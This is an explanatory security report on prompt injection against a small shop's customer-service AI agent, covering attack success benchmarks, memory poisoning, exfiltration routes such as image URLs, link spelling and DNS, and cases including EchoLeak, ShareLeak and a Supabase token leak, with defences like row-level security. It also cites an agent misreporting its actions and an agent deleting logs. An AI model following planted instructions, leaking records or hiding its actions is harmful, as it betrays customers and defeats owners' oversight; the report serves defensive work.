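In September 2026, Anthropic published similar results in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the technical report that accompanies a new model. Gray Swan tested the model with 1,804 attacks selected from its contests. A single attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. In the tool-use scenarios, the rate after 15 attempts rounded to zero. The best model from any other developer in that comparison, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts.

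Anthropic warns that a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security, and its results for Opus 5 are an example. The Decoder gives the model's attack success rate after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark as 2.0%, while the September card gives 4.8%. Between the two reports, Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its reported results. It also changed some of the test conditions, so the new attacks may not account for the whole increase.

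Attacks that adapt to their target succeed far more often. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, learns from its earlier attempts. Gray Swan trained a new version on 40 coding scenarios, using older Claude models, and then ran it on the same scenarios against Fable 5.1. It succeeded in 57% of attempts, and at least once in 38 of the scenarios. With Anthropic's extra detectors switched on, only 13% of attempts succeeded, but Shade still succeeded at least once in 36 scenarios. Anthropic regards this as a stress test because a real attacker can't normally practise on the exact situation or make 200 attempts at it unnoticed.

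All of those successes were against an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's software passes a request to it instead of Fable 5.1 when a filter flags the request as possible hacking. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests directly and followed none of the planted instructions. This is an impressive result for the model, but a shop buys the whole product, and its owner may not know that an older model sometimes takes over.

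David C's claim still holds despite these gains, because it is about the missing boundary inside the model, and Anthropic has reduced the attacks' success rate without adding that boundary. The absence of successful attacks in 129 scenarios doesn't establish that the rate is zero, since a true rate of 2.3% would still produce that result about one time in twenty. But the gains make the missing boundary matter less in practice, and an owner whose agent can only look up delivery dates could reasonably accept a risk of one in a thousand per attack.

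### Repeated attempts

At PromptArmor's lowest attack success rate, 2.4% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts is 1 − 0.976^50, or about 70%. Success becomes more likely than not at 29 attempts. If the 2.4% already covers five attempts, then 50 attempts are ten groups of five, and the chance of at least one success falls to about 22%.

The same calculation for other rates gives:

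| Chance per attempt | After 10 attempts | After 50 | After 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 22% | 63% |
| 2.4% | 22% | 70% | 99% |
| 10% | 65% | 99% | almost 100% |

Anthropic's tests show that real attempts are far from independent. In a browser test of Fable 5.1 without safeguards, the attacker made ten attempts in each of 110 scenarios, and 2.64% of the attempts succeeded. All the successes came from ten scenarios, in which 29 of the 100 attempts succeeded. If attempts had been independent, that overall rate would have produced at least one success in about 26 scenarios.

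An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, shows the same pattern. VentureBeat reports that a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model worked through a graphical interface without safeguards. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 86% after ten attempts. The measured rate of at least one success after 200 attempts was 78.6%.

The formula therefore tends to overstate the danger to an average target but can understate it for a particular one. The shop's set-up might resemble the hundred scenarios where no attempt worked or the ten where nearly a third did, and the owner can't easily find out which.

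Attackers can also reuse successful attacks. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had originally worked against, at least half succeeded again. One template, with small changes, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. A criminal could subscribe to the same agent product as the shop, test attacks on it and send the shop only the message that worked. The owner would then have no series of failed attempts to notice.

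### From a benchmark to one shop

A benchmark rate is the share of attacks that succeed once they reach the model. It doesn't measure how often criminals attempt them, which is a separate question with its own evidence. Applying PromptArmor's lowest rate to all of the shop's 55,000 orders a year would predict 1,320 successful attacks, which is far too high because nearly all of those orders come from honest customers.

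Participants in the contest could also read the whole conversation before writing their attack, and they knew exactly which action the agent had to take. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks and warn against reading them as measures of security in real use. A stranger who writes to the shop normally has to guess which tools the agent has. However, the contest didn't allow attackers to build up a deception over several messages, as a criminal could by email.

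The tasks are different too. PromptArmor tested long professional assignments, such as analysing a bond portfolio, while the shop's agent mostly answers short emails. Some of the harms PromptArmor counted, such as ransomware, need tools the shop's agent doesn't have.

Even for a single product, the attack success rate depends on the test. Without Anthropic's extra detectors, between 0.07% and 57% of attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded. The owner can still use benchmarks to compare products by asking the vendor which model the agent runs on, whether it ever switches to an older one, and how both models performed against attackers who could adapt.

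## How control of the agent becomes access to internal systems

A customer who emails the example shop can't log in to its order system or open its customer records, but the agent that reads the email can do both. If the customer's text can steer the agent, the customer gains access the shop has never given any customer. Programmers have known this problem for decades as the confused deputy.

### The compiler that overwrote the bills

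The name comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Hardy, an operating-system designer, tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute.

1. The compiler recorded statistics about its own use in a file in a system directory. To make this possible, Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file in that directory.
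2. A customer who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output, which helps programmers find errors.
3. Tymshare's billing records were in the same directory. A customer learned the name of that file and gave it to the compiler as the place for the output.
4. The operating system checked whether the compiler could write there. It could, so it overwrote the billing records.

Hardy finds no faulty line of code. The code that wrote the output was correct until someone gave the compiler the wider permission. Banning the billing file's name would have left other sensitive files exposed, and banning the whole directory would have blocked legitimate requests. Hardy writes that the compiler "serves two masters". It had one permission from Tymshare and another from the customer, and no way to specify which one it was using.

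Tymshare's first repair let a program "switch hats". The compiler could request the output file using only the customer's authority, and the operating system would refuse if the customer had no right to the file. But some programs soon needed more than two sets of authority. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are keys that each identify one file and authorise its use. A customer would give the compiler a key to the output file instead of its name, and could not give it a key to the billing records because no customer would have one.

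MITRE's *CWE-441*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, sets three conditions for a program that passes on requests to be vulnerable in this way. The program must have different access from the requester, the requester must be unable to reach the target directly, and the requester must be able to craft a request that the program was never meant to pass on. The shop's agent meets all three. MITRE recommends passing the original requester's identity on to the target, but the shop's order system receives only the agent's token.

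An agent is also harder to fix than the compiler was. The Tymshare customer controlled one file name, while a stranger who steers an agent can influence which tools it calls, on which records and how many times. Having the compiler switch between its own permissions and the customer's worked because a programmer knew whom each piece of output was for. A model can't reliably separate the owner's instructions from the stranger's text.

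### Reach

In the worst case, an outsider who steers an agent can do anything the agent can. David C describes the impact of prompt injection as whatever would happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. In the shop, someone entitled to see one customer record could then read 40,000 of them, issue refunds and edit the suppliers' bank details.

This is an upper limit, since a real attacker may fail or want only one refund. But it is useful because the owner can work it out from the list of permissions, without knowing anything about the model or the attacker.

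A list of the agent's own permissions is incomplete if the agent can read passwords or tokens for other systems. The full list also includes everything those credentials open, everything opened by any further credentials stored there, and so on until no new ones turn up. The PocketOS agent, for example, could reach the live database because it could read a file containing a token for the hosting account.

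For a small firm, getting into the mailbox is often the most important step in this sequence. Many online services let people reset a password through a link sent by email. If the owner registered the courier account under the shop's customer service address, an agent that reads that inbox can also read the courier's reset links.

### Why firewalls and isolated databases do not help

Park's *Pwning Agentic AI Part I* describes a demonstration that the security company Trend Micro published in May 2026. In it, a company has isolated its database, confined its agent to a sandbox and put a firewall in front of everything. It then connects the agent to its support tickets. A stranger submits a ticket containing planted instructions, and the agent copies authentication tokens from the database into a comment thread that customers can read.

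Each defence fails for a different reason. The firewall lets the support ticket through because it is ordinary text that the company wants to receive. The isolated database accepts requests from only a few programs, but the agent is one of them. The sandbox limits the agent to its approved tools, and this attack uses those tools. Permissions by role usually cover whole tables, so an agent that needs one customer's row can read every customer's.

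Park overstates the last point. TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part III*, which concludes the same series, says the simplest way to protect the tokens would have been to deny the agent all access to that table, because an agent that sorts tickets never needs it. Tighter ordinary permissions would have stopped this attack, but they are not enough when the agent needs some rows of a table and must not see the rest, as with the shop's customer records.

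The demonstration also relied on a second flaw, which let the connector write to the database even though its documentation said it could only read. The flaw had been public for more than a year, and the connector had over 100,000 downloads. Park argues that agents make such neglected flaws reachable, because an agent will issue unusual commands that no employee would type by accident.

Trend Micro sells protection against these attacks, and its claim that "your AI agent is already compromised" goes well beyond its evidence. The models that TrendAI names for a related attack, such as GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, are old, and the best current models resist planted instructions far better. The demonstration is therefore weak evidence of how often such an attack would succeed today. Trend Micro's argument about firewalls and isolation doesn't depend on the model, because those defences would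 treat the agent's requests as legitimate even if attackers rarely managed to steer it.

### From one email to other systems

An attack that spreads beyond the agent goes through several stages. Here is how it might look in the shop:

| Stage | What happens | What would stop it | What the logs would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | An email with planted instructions arrives | Very little, since the shop wants email from strangers | An ordinary message |
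| Steering | The model follows the instructions | A more resistant model or a filter, some of the time | Possibly failed tool calls from earlier attempts |
| Tool call | The agent searches old support tickets | Access to the sender's own tickets only | A valid request from the agent's account |
| Discovery | A ticket contains the courier password, and the agent puts it in its reply | No passwords in tickets, files or emails | A search that the customer's question doesn't explain |
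| Use elsewhere | The outsider logs in to the courier account | A second login step, or a password that has since changed | Nothing in the agent's log, but an unfamiliar login at the courier |
| Persistence | The agent stores a false instruction or passes it to another agent | Memory that only staff can change, and checks between agents | A new memory entry, if the product records them |

An attacker who only wants a refund can stop at the tool call without completing the rest of the chain. The owner only has to break the chain at one point, and can do so more reliably at the later stages than at the first two. For example, if the owner keeps passwords out of the tickets, no email can trick the agent into leaking them from there.

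According to the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, actions under a trusted agent's identity produce log records that look legitimate, which delays detection. The order system's log would show that the agent read a record, but not which email led it to do so. TrendAI therefore recommends logging every tool call with the time, its full input and output, and the text that triggered it. It warns that connectors may not do this unless someone sets it up.

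David C also suggests watching for failed calls, because attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works. Another simple check is a limit on tool calls per task. If the shop's agent normally needs two or three calls to answer an email, an email that leads to forty is worth reviewing.

An agent's account of its work can't replace a log. In one of TrendAI's demonstrations, an agent reported only that it had updated a ticket's priority, though it had also encrypted every customer's email address. The planted instructions that caused the damage can also affect the agent's summary. For the same reason, a person who approves an agent's actions needs to see the actual request, including how many records it would change.

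An agent should also be unable to alter its own logs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners imagine an employee asking an update agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The employee has no authority over those logs, but the agent does, and it deletes them.

### Keys in files and tickets

Agents can come across credentials without an attacker's involvement. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* that a coding assistant couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it read through the settings stored on the computer and exposed live passwords. An attacker who can steer an agent only has to get it to do the same.

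Small firms leave credentials in many places. An employee messages a password to a colleague, or a web developer emails the hosting details. People are unlikely to reread these old messages, but an agent can search years of them in seconds.

Switching off the agent won't cancel a key that an outsider has already copied. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend replacing permanent keys with ones that expire when a job is done, so a stolen key soon stops working. A small business can rarely arrange this for services it buys, but it can change every password it finds in its tickets and turn on a second login step.

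The owner can also plant a decoy, such as a fake key or a fake customer, among the real records and raise an alarm whenever an agent reads it, as TrendAI suggests. No legitimate task requires reading the decoy, so the alarm works however the attacker phrased the email.

### Poisoned memory

A model retains nothing from one conversation to the next. Many agents therefore have a memory, a store of notes that the agent's software writes during or after a task and later adds to the model's input when they seem relevant. Memory poisoning means getting a false note into that store.

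*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely says the user prefers to have invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but one with memory might save the preference and forward every future invoice, long after the email is no longer in its input.

Researchers tested five open-source memory systems with an agent that worked through sequences of ordinary tasks, such as handling email and bank payments. They planted text once, in a single tool result during the first task. Under simple attacks, an agent running GPT-5.6 Luna did what the attacker wanted in at least one later task in 15% to 46% of the sequences, depending on the memory system. When the researchers tailored the text to each system, the range rose to between 30% and 71%.

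The damage can come in a later task than the one that exposed the agent to the attack. In the tailored attacks on one system, Mem0, the agent did what the attacker wanted during the first task in about 10% of sequences, but during at least one later task in 40%. An employee who checked the agent's reply to the original email would often have found nothing wrong.

Poisoned memories have less effect when the agent's memory also holds plenty of ordinary history. When Yang and colleagues first loaded each system with about 50 harmless conversations, the agent followed the attacker in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and with one system it never did. A busy shop would build up that much history within days. But even a low rate adds up over many tasks, and with the most vulnerable system the attack still worked at least once in 45% of the task sequences.

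Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, split the attack into three steps. The system has to store the false note, retrieve it in a later conversation and then act on it, so the chance of success is

P(stored) × P(retrieved, if stored) × P(acted on, if retrieved).

Models differ most at the first step, when the agent stores the false memory. GPT-5.5 stored up to 99.8% of the false memories, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 15 of the 200 that were meant to cause harmful actions, so at most 7.5% of those attacks could succeed against it. The last step, when the agent acts on the memory, offers much less protection. Once an agent had retrieved a false memory, it took the action the attacker wanted in 60% to 89% of tests across models. Both models now have successors, but the pattern suggests that the best way to stop this attack is to keep the agent from storing the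 false memory.

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) observe in *When Agents Remember Too Much* that agents with long-term memory tend to keep every interaction. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) found in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that agents which save and retrieve notes more readily are easier to exploit, and that existing defences against prompt injection don't cover memory poisoning. Some memory systems write their notes in a separate process after the conversation, so a check during the conversation can't catch a false note.

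Memory poisoning already happens outside laboratories, although the best-documented use is advertising. Microsoft (2026) found companies hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking one may make a visitor's AI assistant remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. A criminal could use the same method to plant a false supplier or a forwarding address in the assistant's memory.

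Deleting the original false note may not be enough after an attack, because an agent that acts on it can write new notes about what it did. In the tailored attacks by Yang and colleagues, 37% to 63% of the later tasks that retrieved poisoned notes retrieved at least one of these newer notes. The owner would do better to erase the memory, or restore a version from before the attack, than to search for the bad entry. An agent that answers questions about parcels can look up the facts in the order system each time and may not need a memory.

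### Agents that trust other agents

False instructions can also persist by moving to another agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give two hypothetical examples in their May 2026 guidance.

In one scenario, other agents come to rely on the output of a purchasing agent with broad access and stop checking it. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the purchasing agent uses. The tool seems low-risk on its own, but compromising it gives the attacker the agent's permissions, which are enough to change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert.

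The second scenario is closer to what a small business might face. An agent sorts support tickets and looks up customers' accounts. The organisation adds another company's scheduling component without examining its permissions, and an attacker compromises that component. The agent keeps relying on permission checks from when it started up, so the attacker can use account functions that should need a fresh check each time. Because this agent isn't isolated from the ones that handle billing and refunds, the attacker moves on to those, reads data and manipulates payments.

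Suppose the example shop, which has only a support agent, buys a second agent for its bookkeeping. The support agent writes "refund approved" in an order's notes, and the bookkeeping agent pays out when it finds those words. A customer who can steer the support agent can then make the bookkeeping agent pay out too, without ever contacting it. The bookkeeping agent should treat the note as outside text, because a stranger's email may have produced it. Checking the refund against the order and the payment record would stop the attack, and the two agents' logs together would show that no employee had approved the payout.

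### Dropping to the sender's permissions

David C quotes a rule from an exchange on X between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from a party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. A firm wouldn't let a random person who emails it use its internal tools, so a model reading that person's email shouldn't be able to use them either.

The rule can be written as an intersection of sets. Let *A* be the permissions that the owner gave the agent, and let *P*₁ to *P*ₙ be the permissions of each party whose text is in the model's input. The agent's effective permissions *E* are then

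*E* = *A* ∩ *P*₁ ∩ *P*₂ ∩ … ∩ *P*ₙ

The agent may do something only if the owner allowed it and every one of those parties could have done it too. If a customer who has logged in to the shop's website sends a message about order 4417, the rule gives:

| The agent's permission (*A*) | The customer's permission (*P*) | What remains (*E*) |
|---|---|---|
| Read all 40,000 customer records | See their own record | That record |
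| Read all orders | See their own orders | Those orders |
| Change any delivery address | Change their own before dispatch | The same |
| Issue refunds | Ask for a refund | None, but the agent can pass on the request |
| Send email to anyone | Receive replies from the shop | Replies to that customer |
| Edit supplier details | None | None |

If the message contains planted instructions and the model follows them, the attacker gets only what the customer could have had by asking. The message no longer gives access to the other 39,999 records. The rule doesn't prevent dishonest refund claims, or misuse of a customer's account by someone who has stolen the password.

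An ordinary email is much weaker evidence of identity than a login, because anyone can sign a message with a customer's name and attackers can forge sender addresses. Until the shop has confirmed who sent the email, *P* should contain only what the shop would tell a stranger, such as its opening hours and returns policy. The agent could reply with a login link for the customer.

The limit has to be enforced outside the model, because planted text could get the model to ignore it. TrendAI describes one way to do this, row-level security, in which the database itself returns only the current customer's rows. This is close to Hardy's capabilities, since the agent would in effect receive a key to one customer's records instead of the whole table.

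The lower permissions must also last as long as the customer's email remains in the agent's input. If the agent moves on to a supplier's bill in the same conversation, the email is still there, so the agent needs to start a new conversation without it before regaining its other permissions. Any note saved to memory from the email should also carry the customer's permissions. Otherwise, the agent could later mistake a stranger's request for the owner's.

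### Would the agent still be useful?

Customers can already see their orders and change their addresses on the website, so the owner may wonder why the shop should pay for an agent that can do no more than that.

Customers write to shops, and someone has to read their messages. To answer a question about a late parcel, the agent needs that customer's order and the ability to reply, and it keeps both if it loses access to other customers' data. It saves time mainly by understanding the message and writing an answer, neither of which requires that data.

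The objection is stronger for refunds, which a customer can't issue. TrendAI proposes splitting the work between two agents that have different permissions and communicate only through a fixed form. In its example, one agent reads support tickets and the other can change a ticket's priority. The first can send the second only a ticket number and a priority of 1, 2 or 3. An attacker who completely controls the reading agent can give a ticket the wrong priority, but has no field for any other instruction.

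In the shop, the form could hold an order number and a reason chosen from a short list. Software with no model in it would check that the order belongs to the logged-in customer, that the return period hasn't ended and that nobody has refunded the order already. It could then refund the card used for the order, up to a limit set by the owner, and send larger claims to a person. An attacker could still enter a false reason, as any dishonest customer could. Adding a free-text comment box that another agent reads would undo the protection.

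Some jobs don't fit this design. For example, the owner still has to phone a supplier who writes with new bank details. The intersection of permissions also shrinks quickly when the agent reads text from several people at once. Two customers have almost no permissions in common, so an agent that read thirty complaints together could do little more than summarise them. To do more, it would have to handle each complaint separately.

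In practice, a ready-made agent may offer no way to apply the rule. The owner can still limit *E* by making *A* smaller, because *E* can never be larger than *A*. Once the owner removes a permission, no stranger who writes to the shop can use it, whether or not the product can tell senders apart.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners go further and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since dropping or simplifying the task may be safer. Read literally, the first recommendation rules out the shop's agent as the owner set it up, because it can read 40,000 people's details and move money.

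The agencies wrote this strict standard for government and critical infrastructure as well as industry. But the risk of a task depends heavily on the agent's permissions. An agent that can only look up a logged-in customer's order and reply to that customer comes close to meeting the standard. The same agent with access to every record does not, even if it answers the same emails.

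## Theft of customer records

The example shop's agent can read all 40,000 customer records, and strangers write much of the text it works on. An attacker who steers the agent by planting instructions in that text still has to get the records out of the shop. An agent can send data out by email, but also in ways an owner might not expect, such as displaying a picture, opening a web page or replying to a product review.

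### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data through an agent:

- access to private data, such as the shop's customer records;
- exposure to untrusted content, which here means outside text;
- a way to communicate externally, such as a "send email" tool.

This kind of theft needs all three. Planted text has to reach the model, the model has to be able to fetch the data, and the data has to reach the attacker. The owner can break the route by removing any one of them:

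| Without | What the shop's agent could still do | What an attacker would get |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | Answer questions from the published returns policy | Only what is already on the website |
| Outside text | Report on stock counts that the shop produced itself | No chance to give the agent instructions |
| A way out | Sort incoming email into folders | Perhaps control of the agent, but no records |

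Willison thinks the agent's ability to send data out is generally the easiest part of an attack to remove. OpenAI took that approach in June 2026 with Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that limits outgoing web requests. The setting doesn't stop planted text from reaching the model, and OpenAI warns that such text can still distort ChatGPT's answers.

The shop's agent can't do customer service without reading customers' emails and replying to them, even though an attacker could put instructions in an email and receive private data in the reply. The owner's best option is to reduce how much private data the agent can read.

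The trifecta only describes theft by planted text. A thief with a stolen token, as in the Drift theft, doesn't need the agent to read outside text or use its tools. An agent that can't send data out may still be able to change a supplier's bank details.

### Ways out besides email

Many chat windows and email programs display a picture by fetching it from a web address. Planted text can get the model to write an address on the attacker's server with a customer's name and phone number at the end. When the reply appears on an employee's screen, the browser automatically requests the picture, and the attacker's server records the whole address. A link can carry data in the same way, but somebody has to click it. Willison counts both as external communication, so an agent with no email tool can still have the full trifecta.

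Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes an example from May 2026. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its own user without asking for approval. These emails could contain images hosted on an attacker's server, so opening one sent requests to that server even though the email itself stayed inside the firm. The requests could include links for downloading the user's files without a login.

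Anthropic tried to prevent such leaks by letting Claude open only web addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, so it couldn't compose a new address with data in it. In July 2026, Ayush Paul showed that Claude could also follow links on pages it had already opened. Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and got Claude to spell out the user's name by choosing links, which the site's log recorded. Paul also obtained the user's home city and employer before Anthropic closed the gap.

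An agent can also leak data by writing it on a page that the attacker can read. In a 2025 demonstration with GitHub's official connector, an agent read a stranger's public comment, looked up the private projects of the agent's user and listed their names in a public proposal. In another, with Atlassian's connector, the agent put internal data into the attacker's support ticket. The shop would have the same problem if its agent answered product reviews or wrote order notes that customers could see. Blocking unknown web addresses wouldn't help, because the data would go only to the shop's own website.

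An agent can sometimes leak customer records in an ordinary reply. Tenable, a security company, built a test booking agent with a tool called "get item", which seemed to return one booking at a time. When the testers asked for bookings 23 to 25, the agent called the tool repeatedly and showed them the customers' credit card information. They didn't need planted instructions or clever wording. A chat agent has to read the customer's question and answer it, so the only way to keep customer A's data from customer B is to prevent the agent from fetching it during B's conversation.

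### How often a leak goes unnoticed

In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay (2026) measured how visible such leaks are. They gave an agent a secret key and the instruction "summarize this page". The page contained planted instructions to send the key to a server the researchers controlled. They tried four places for the planted instructions, with and without a redirect from another address, and asked for the key either in one request or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times.

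The agent contacted the server in 423 of the 480 runs, or 88.1%. In 95% of the successful attacks, its final reply looked harmless, so an employee who read only that reply would have noticed nothing. The agent did not contact the server in any of 120 runs with harmless pages.

Asking for the key in pieces made the attack harder to spot, because a filter looking for a complete key would have found nothing suspicious in any single request. It also made the attack less reliable. The agent contacted the server in about 99% of runs when it had to send one request and in 77% when it had to send four.

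The researchers then tested defences against the simplest version of the attack, with 30 runs for each:

| Defence | Runs in which the agent reached the server |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Markers around the page's text, labelling it as untrusted | 100% |
| An instruction never to obey web content | 67% |
| Both | 57% |
| A list of approved web domains, enforced outside the model | 0% |

The agent still tried to contact the server in every run with the approved list, but the software blocked each request. This supports blocking unapproved connections instead of relying on the model to refuse.

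The 88.1% rate is a poor estimate for a commercial product, however. The agent used Qwen2.5 7B, a small, old model, and the researchers put the key directly into its input. Lan and colleagues call their rates a lower bound because the planted text was simple, but they also admit that the rest of the set-up favoured the attacker. The approved list's perfect score is similarly limited because the test server was clearly not on the list.

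An agent's vulnerability to data theft can depend heavily on which model it uses. Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*, asked an agent to summarise a blog post that contained hidden instructions in white text on a white background. The instructions were to fetch a secret from a company's knowledge base and send it out through the agent's web tool. The attack succeeded in 72.4% of tests against Grok 4 and in none against GPT-5 nano. These models date from 2025 or earlier.

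Newer results are much better. In August 2026, Anthropic published a test of its coding agent, Claude Code, that it had commissioned from Trajectory Labs. None of 720 attacks succeeded against three recent Claude models in a mode that automatically screens the agent's actions. An Anthropic employee suggested that the article should have been titled "defeating the lethal trifecta", but Willison wanted more independent confirmation and doubted that the screening could catch a malicious software package whose installation looks like a normal step. The result is strong evidence that Claude Code can resist such attacks in that mode, but it doesn't cover a ready-made customer service agent with different software around the model.

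### Demonstrations and thefts

Researchers found and demonstrated the flaws in the three cases below. There is no public record of criminals using any of them to steal a firm's data.

Reports often blur the difference between research demonstrations and actual thefts. The headline of Fadilpašić's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026) refers to a "campaign" to steal data from victims, but the article describes research by the security company Cato Networks. OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, treats another flaw as having caused actual harm. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click*, from Thailand's national cybersecurity team, ThaiCERT, describes the same flaw as one that researchers demonstrated and Microsoft has already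 fixed.

A demonstration shows that an attack worked on a particular product with particular settings, but it doesn't show how many firms had those settings or whether a criminal ever tried the attack. The lack of known thefts is weak evidence of safety, because a firm may not notice a leak if the agent's reply looks normal.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that can search a user's email and documents. In January 2025, the security company Aim Labs reported a flaw in it, later named EchoLeak, that let an outsider take data by sending one email. According to Willison's summary, the attack worked like this:

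1. The email addressed its human recipient and never mentioned AI, so Microsoft's filter for planted instructions didn't recognise it.
2. It included sections that looked like guides to ordinary office matters, such as taking leave. When the employee later asked Copilot about one of these, Copilot's search could find the email and add it to the model's input.
3. The planted text told the model to pick the most sensitive information in its input and put it in the address of a picture.
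4. Copilot normally removed pictures from outside addresses, but its filter missed a less common way of writing them.
5. The browser would load pictures only from approved domains. One of these belonged to Microsoft Teams and forwarded requests to other addresses, including the attacker's.

The employee didn't have to click a link or open the email. The attacker could get whatever was in the model's input at that moment, such as documents and earlier messages, but not the whole mailbox at once. Microsoft was rolling out a fix by June 2025.

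EchoLeak got past the kind of approved list that worked perfectly in the eBay experiment, because an address on the list passed the data on. In June 2026, Varonis, a data security company, demonstrated SearchLeak, which used the same weakness. Bing's image search was on Copilot's approved list and fetched a page from the attacker's server. The attack needed one click on a link to a genuine Microsoft address. On December 3, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) described three more ways to take data from Copilot by email without a click.

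### Forms that reach Copilot Studio and Agentforce

Businesses use Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce to build their own agents. In April 2026, Capsule Security disclosed that outsiders could take customer data from agents on both platforms by filling in a form. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) describes the two attacks.

In the Microsoft case, called ShareLeak, the attacker wrote instructions in a form field such as "comments". The agent read the form, looked up customers' names, addresses and phone numbers in connected lists, and emailed them out. Microsoft's safety system flagged the activity as suspicious but didn't stop the data from being sent. Microsoft patched the flaw on its own servers, so its customers didn't have to do anything. STAR Labs' *Copilot Studio* (2026), a page that tracks the flaw, lists Microsoft's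 assessment as "Not Exploited".

In the Salesforce case, PipeLeak, the attacker planted instructions in the public form that potential customers use to contact a company. The agent followed them only when an employee asked it to review the new enquiry. It then retrieved other people's records and emailed them to the attacker. It could do this in bulk, so one form gave access to many records.

Salesforce acknowledged the prompt injection but called the leak "configuration-specific", because businesses using the agent could require a person to approve its emails. Capsule replied that manual approval defeats the purpose of an autonomous agent. Capsule is right that a safeguard that is off by default will not protect many small firms. But an owner could require approval only for emails to addresses not on the customer's record, so most replies would stay automatic. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks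 Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* (2026), another AI-generated database entry, mentions patches from both companies.

Agentforce had already had a similar problem called ForcedLeak, which Noma Security found in July 2025 (The Hacker News, 2025). The attack used the same kind of form but sent the data out through an image. Salesforce's list of approved domains still included one whose registration had expired, and the researchers registered it themselves. Salesforce corrected the list and added a check on outgoing links.

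In September 2026, researchers at Zenity Labs disclosed a way round that check. They again planted text in a form and had the agent collect company names and the value of sales deals (Poireault, 2026, *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*). This time the data left through DNS, the system that computers use to look up web domains. An attacker who runs the lookup server for a domain can receive data as part of the name that a computer looks up. Salesforce fixed the flaw on August 18.

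Each fix blocked one route for sending data out, but the agent still read forms submitted by strangers and still had access to other customers' records. A fix can be even narrower. After an earlier Copilot Studio demonstration in 2025, Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* reported that Microsoft's fix seemed mainly to recognise and block the specific wording the researchers had used.

### A support ticket and a Supabase database

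Supabase provides databases for websites and apps, and a small firm that has built its own online shop might well use it. In July 2025, Willison described a demonstration by the company General Analysis in which a developer connected the coding tool Cursor to a Supabase database and then asked for the latest support tickets.

One ticket contained planted instructions. The agent read a private table of access tokens and copied its contents into a new message in the same ticket, where the attacker could read them. The agent didn't need email or web access, because Supabase's connector let it read the private table, read the attacker's message and write the reply. The demonstration exposed tokens, but the agent's key would also have given it access to a table of customers.

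Supabase's documentation already recommended a read-only setting, which would have stopped the attack by preventing the agent from writing to the ticket. Willison still considered the risk enormous with read-only access and wanted clearer warnings. For example, an agent that can also open web pages can read the data through Supabase and send it out by including it in a web address it opens.

### Why databases are a special case

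A shop's website normally sends its database a few fixed queries, such as one that finds a single order by its number. An agent with a general database tool writes its own queries, which could include a valid SQL request for every customer's address. The parameterised queries that stop SQL injection don't prevent this, because they only protect commands that a programmer wrote in advance.

An agent can also use a single short database command to copy an entire table into another one, without the records passing through the model. If the attacker can read the second table, the size of the theft no longer depends on how much the model can write. Writing out 40,000 records of 100 characters each would take four million characters, far more than fits in an ordinary reply.

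An attacker can also plant text in a database, for example through a delivery note, and it stays there until somebody with more access reads it. If an employee asks the agent to list the week's unusual delivery notes, the agent reads the planted text while working with the employee's permissions. Checking who is using the agent won't reveal the attacker, because the user is an honest employee.

Databases often have an administrator key for maintenance that bypasses the limits on ordinary users. In the Supabase demonstration, the agent used such a key, called `service_role`, so any rules the firm had about who may see each record would not have applied to the agent.

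### Row-level security

Row-level security supplements permissions for whole tables with a rule that the database checks for each row, every time someone tries to read or change it. In PostgreSQL, the system behind Supabase, a rule for the shop's customer table could look like this:

`CREATE POLICY own_record ON customers USING (customer_id = logged_in_customer());`

The last part stands for a function that returns the logged-in customer's number. Once the developer turns on row-level security for the table, the database limits every query on it to rows with that number. If the agent requests all customer records during customer 31207's conversation, it gets only that customer's record.

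| What the agent asks for | With an administrator key | With row-level security |
|---|---|---|
| This customer's record | 1 record | 1 record |
| Another customer's record | 1 record | Nothing |
| All customer records | 40,000 records | 1 record |

The result is the same even if the planted text completely fooled the model. The smaller number of records also matters after a theft, because it affects how many people the shop may be legally required to notify.

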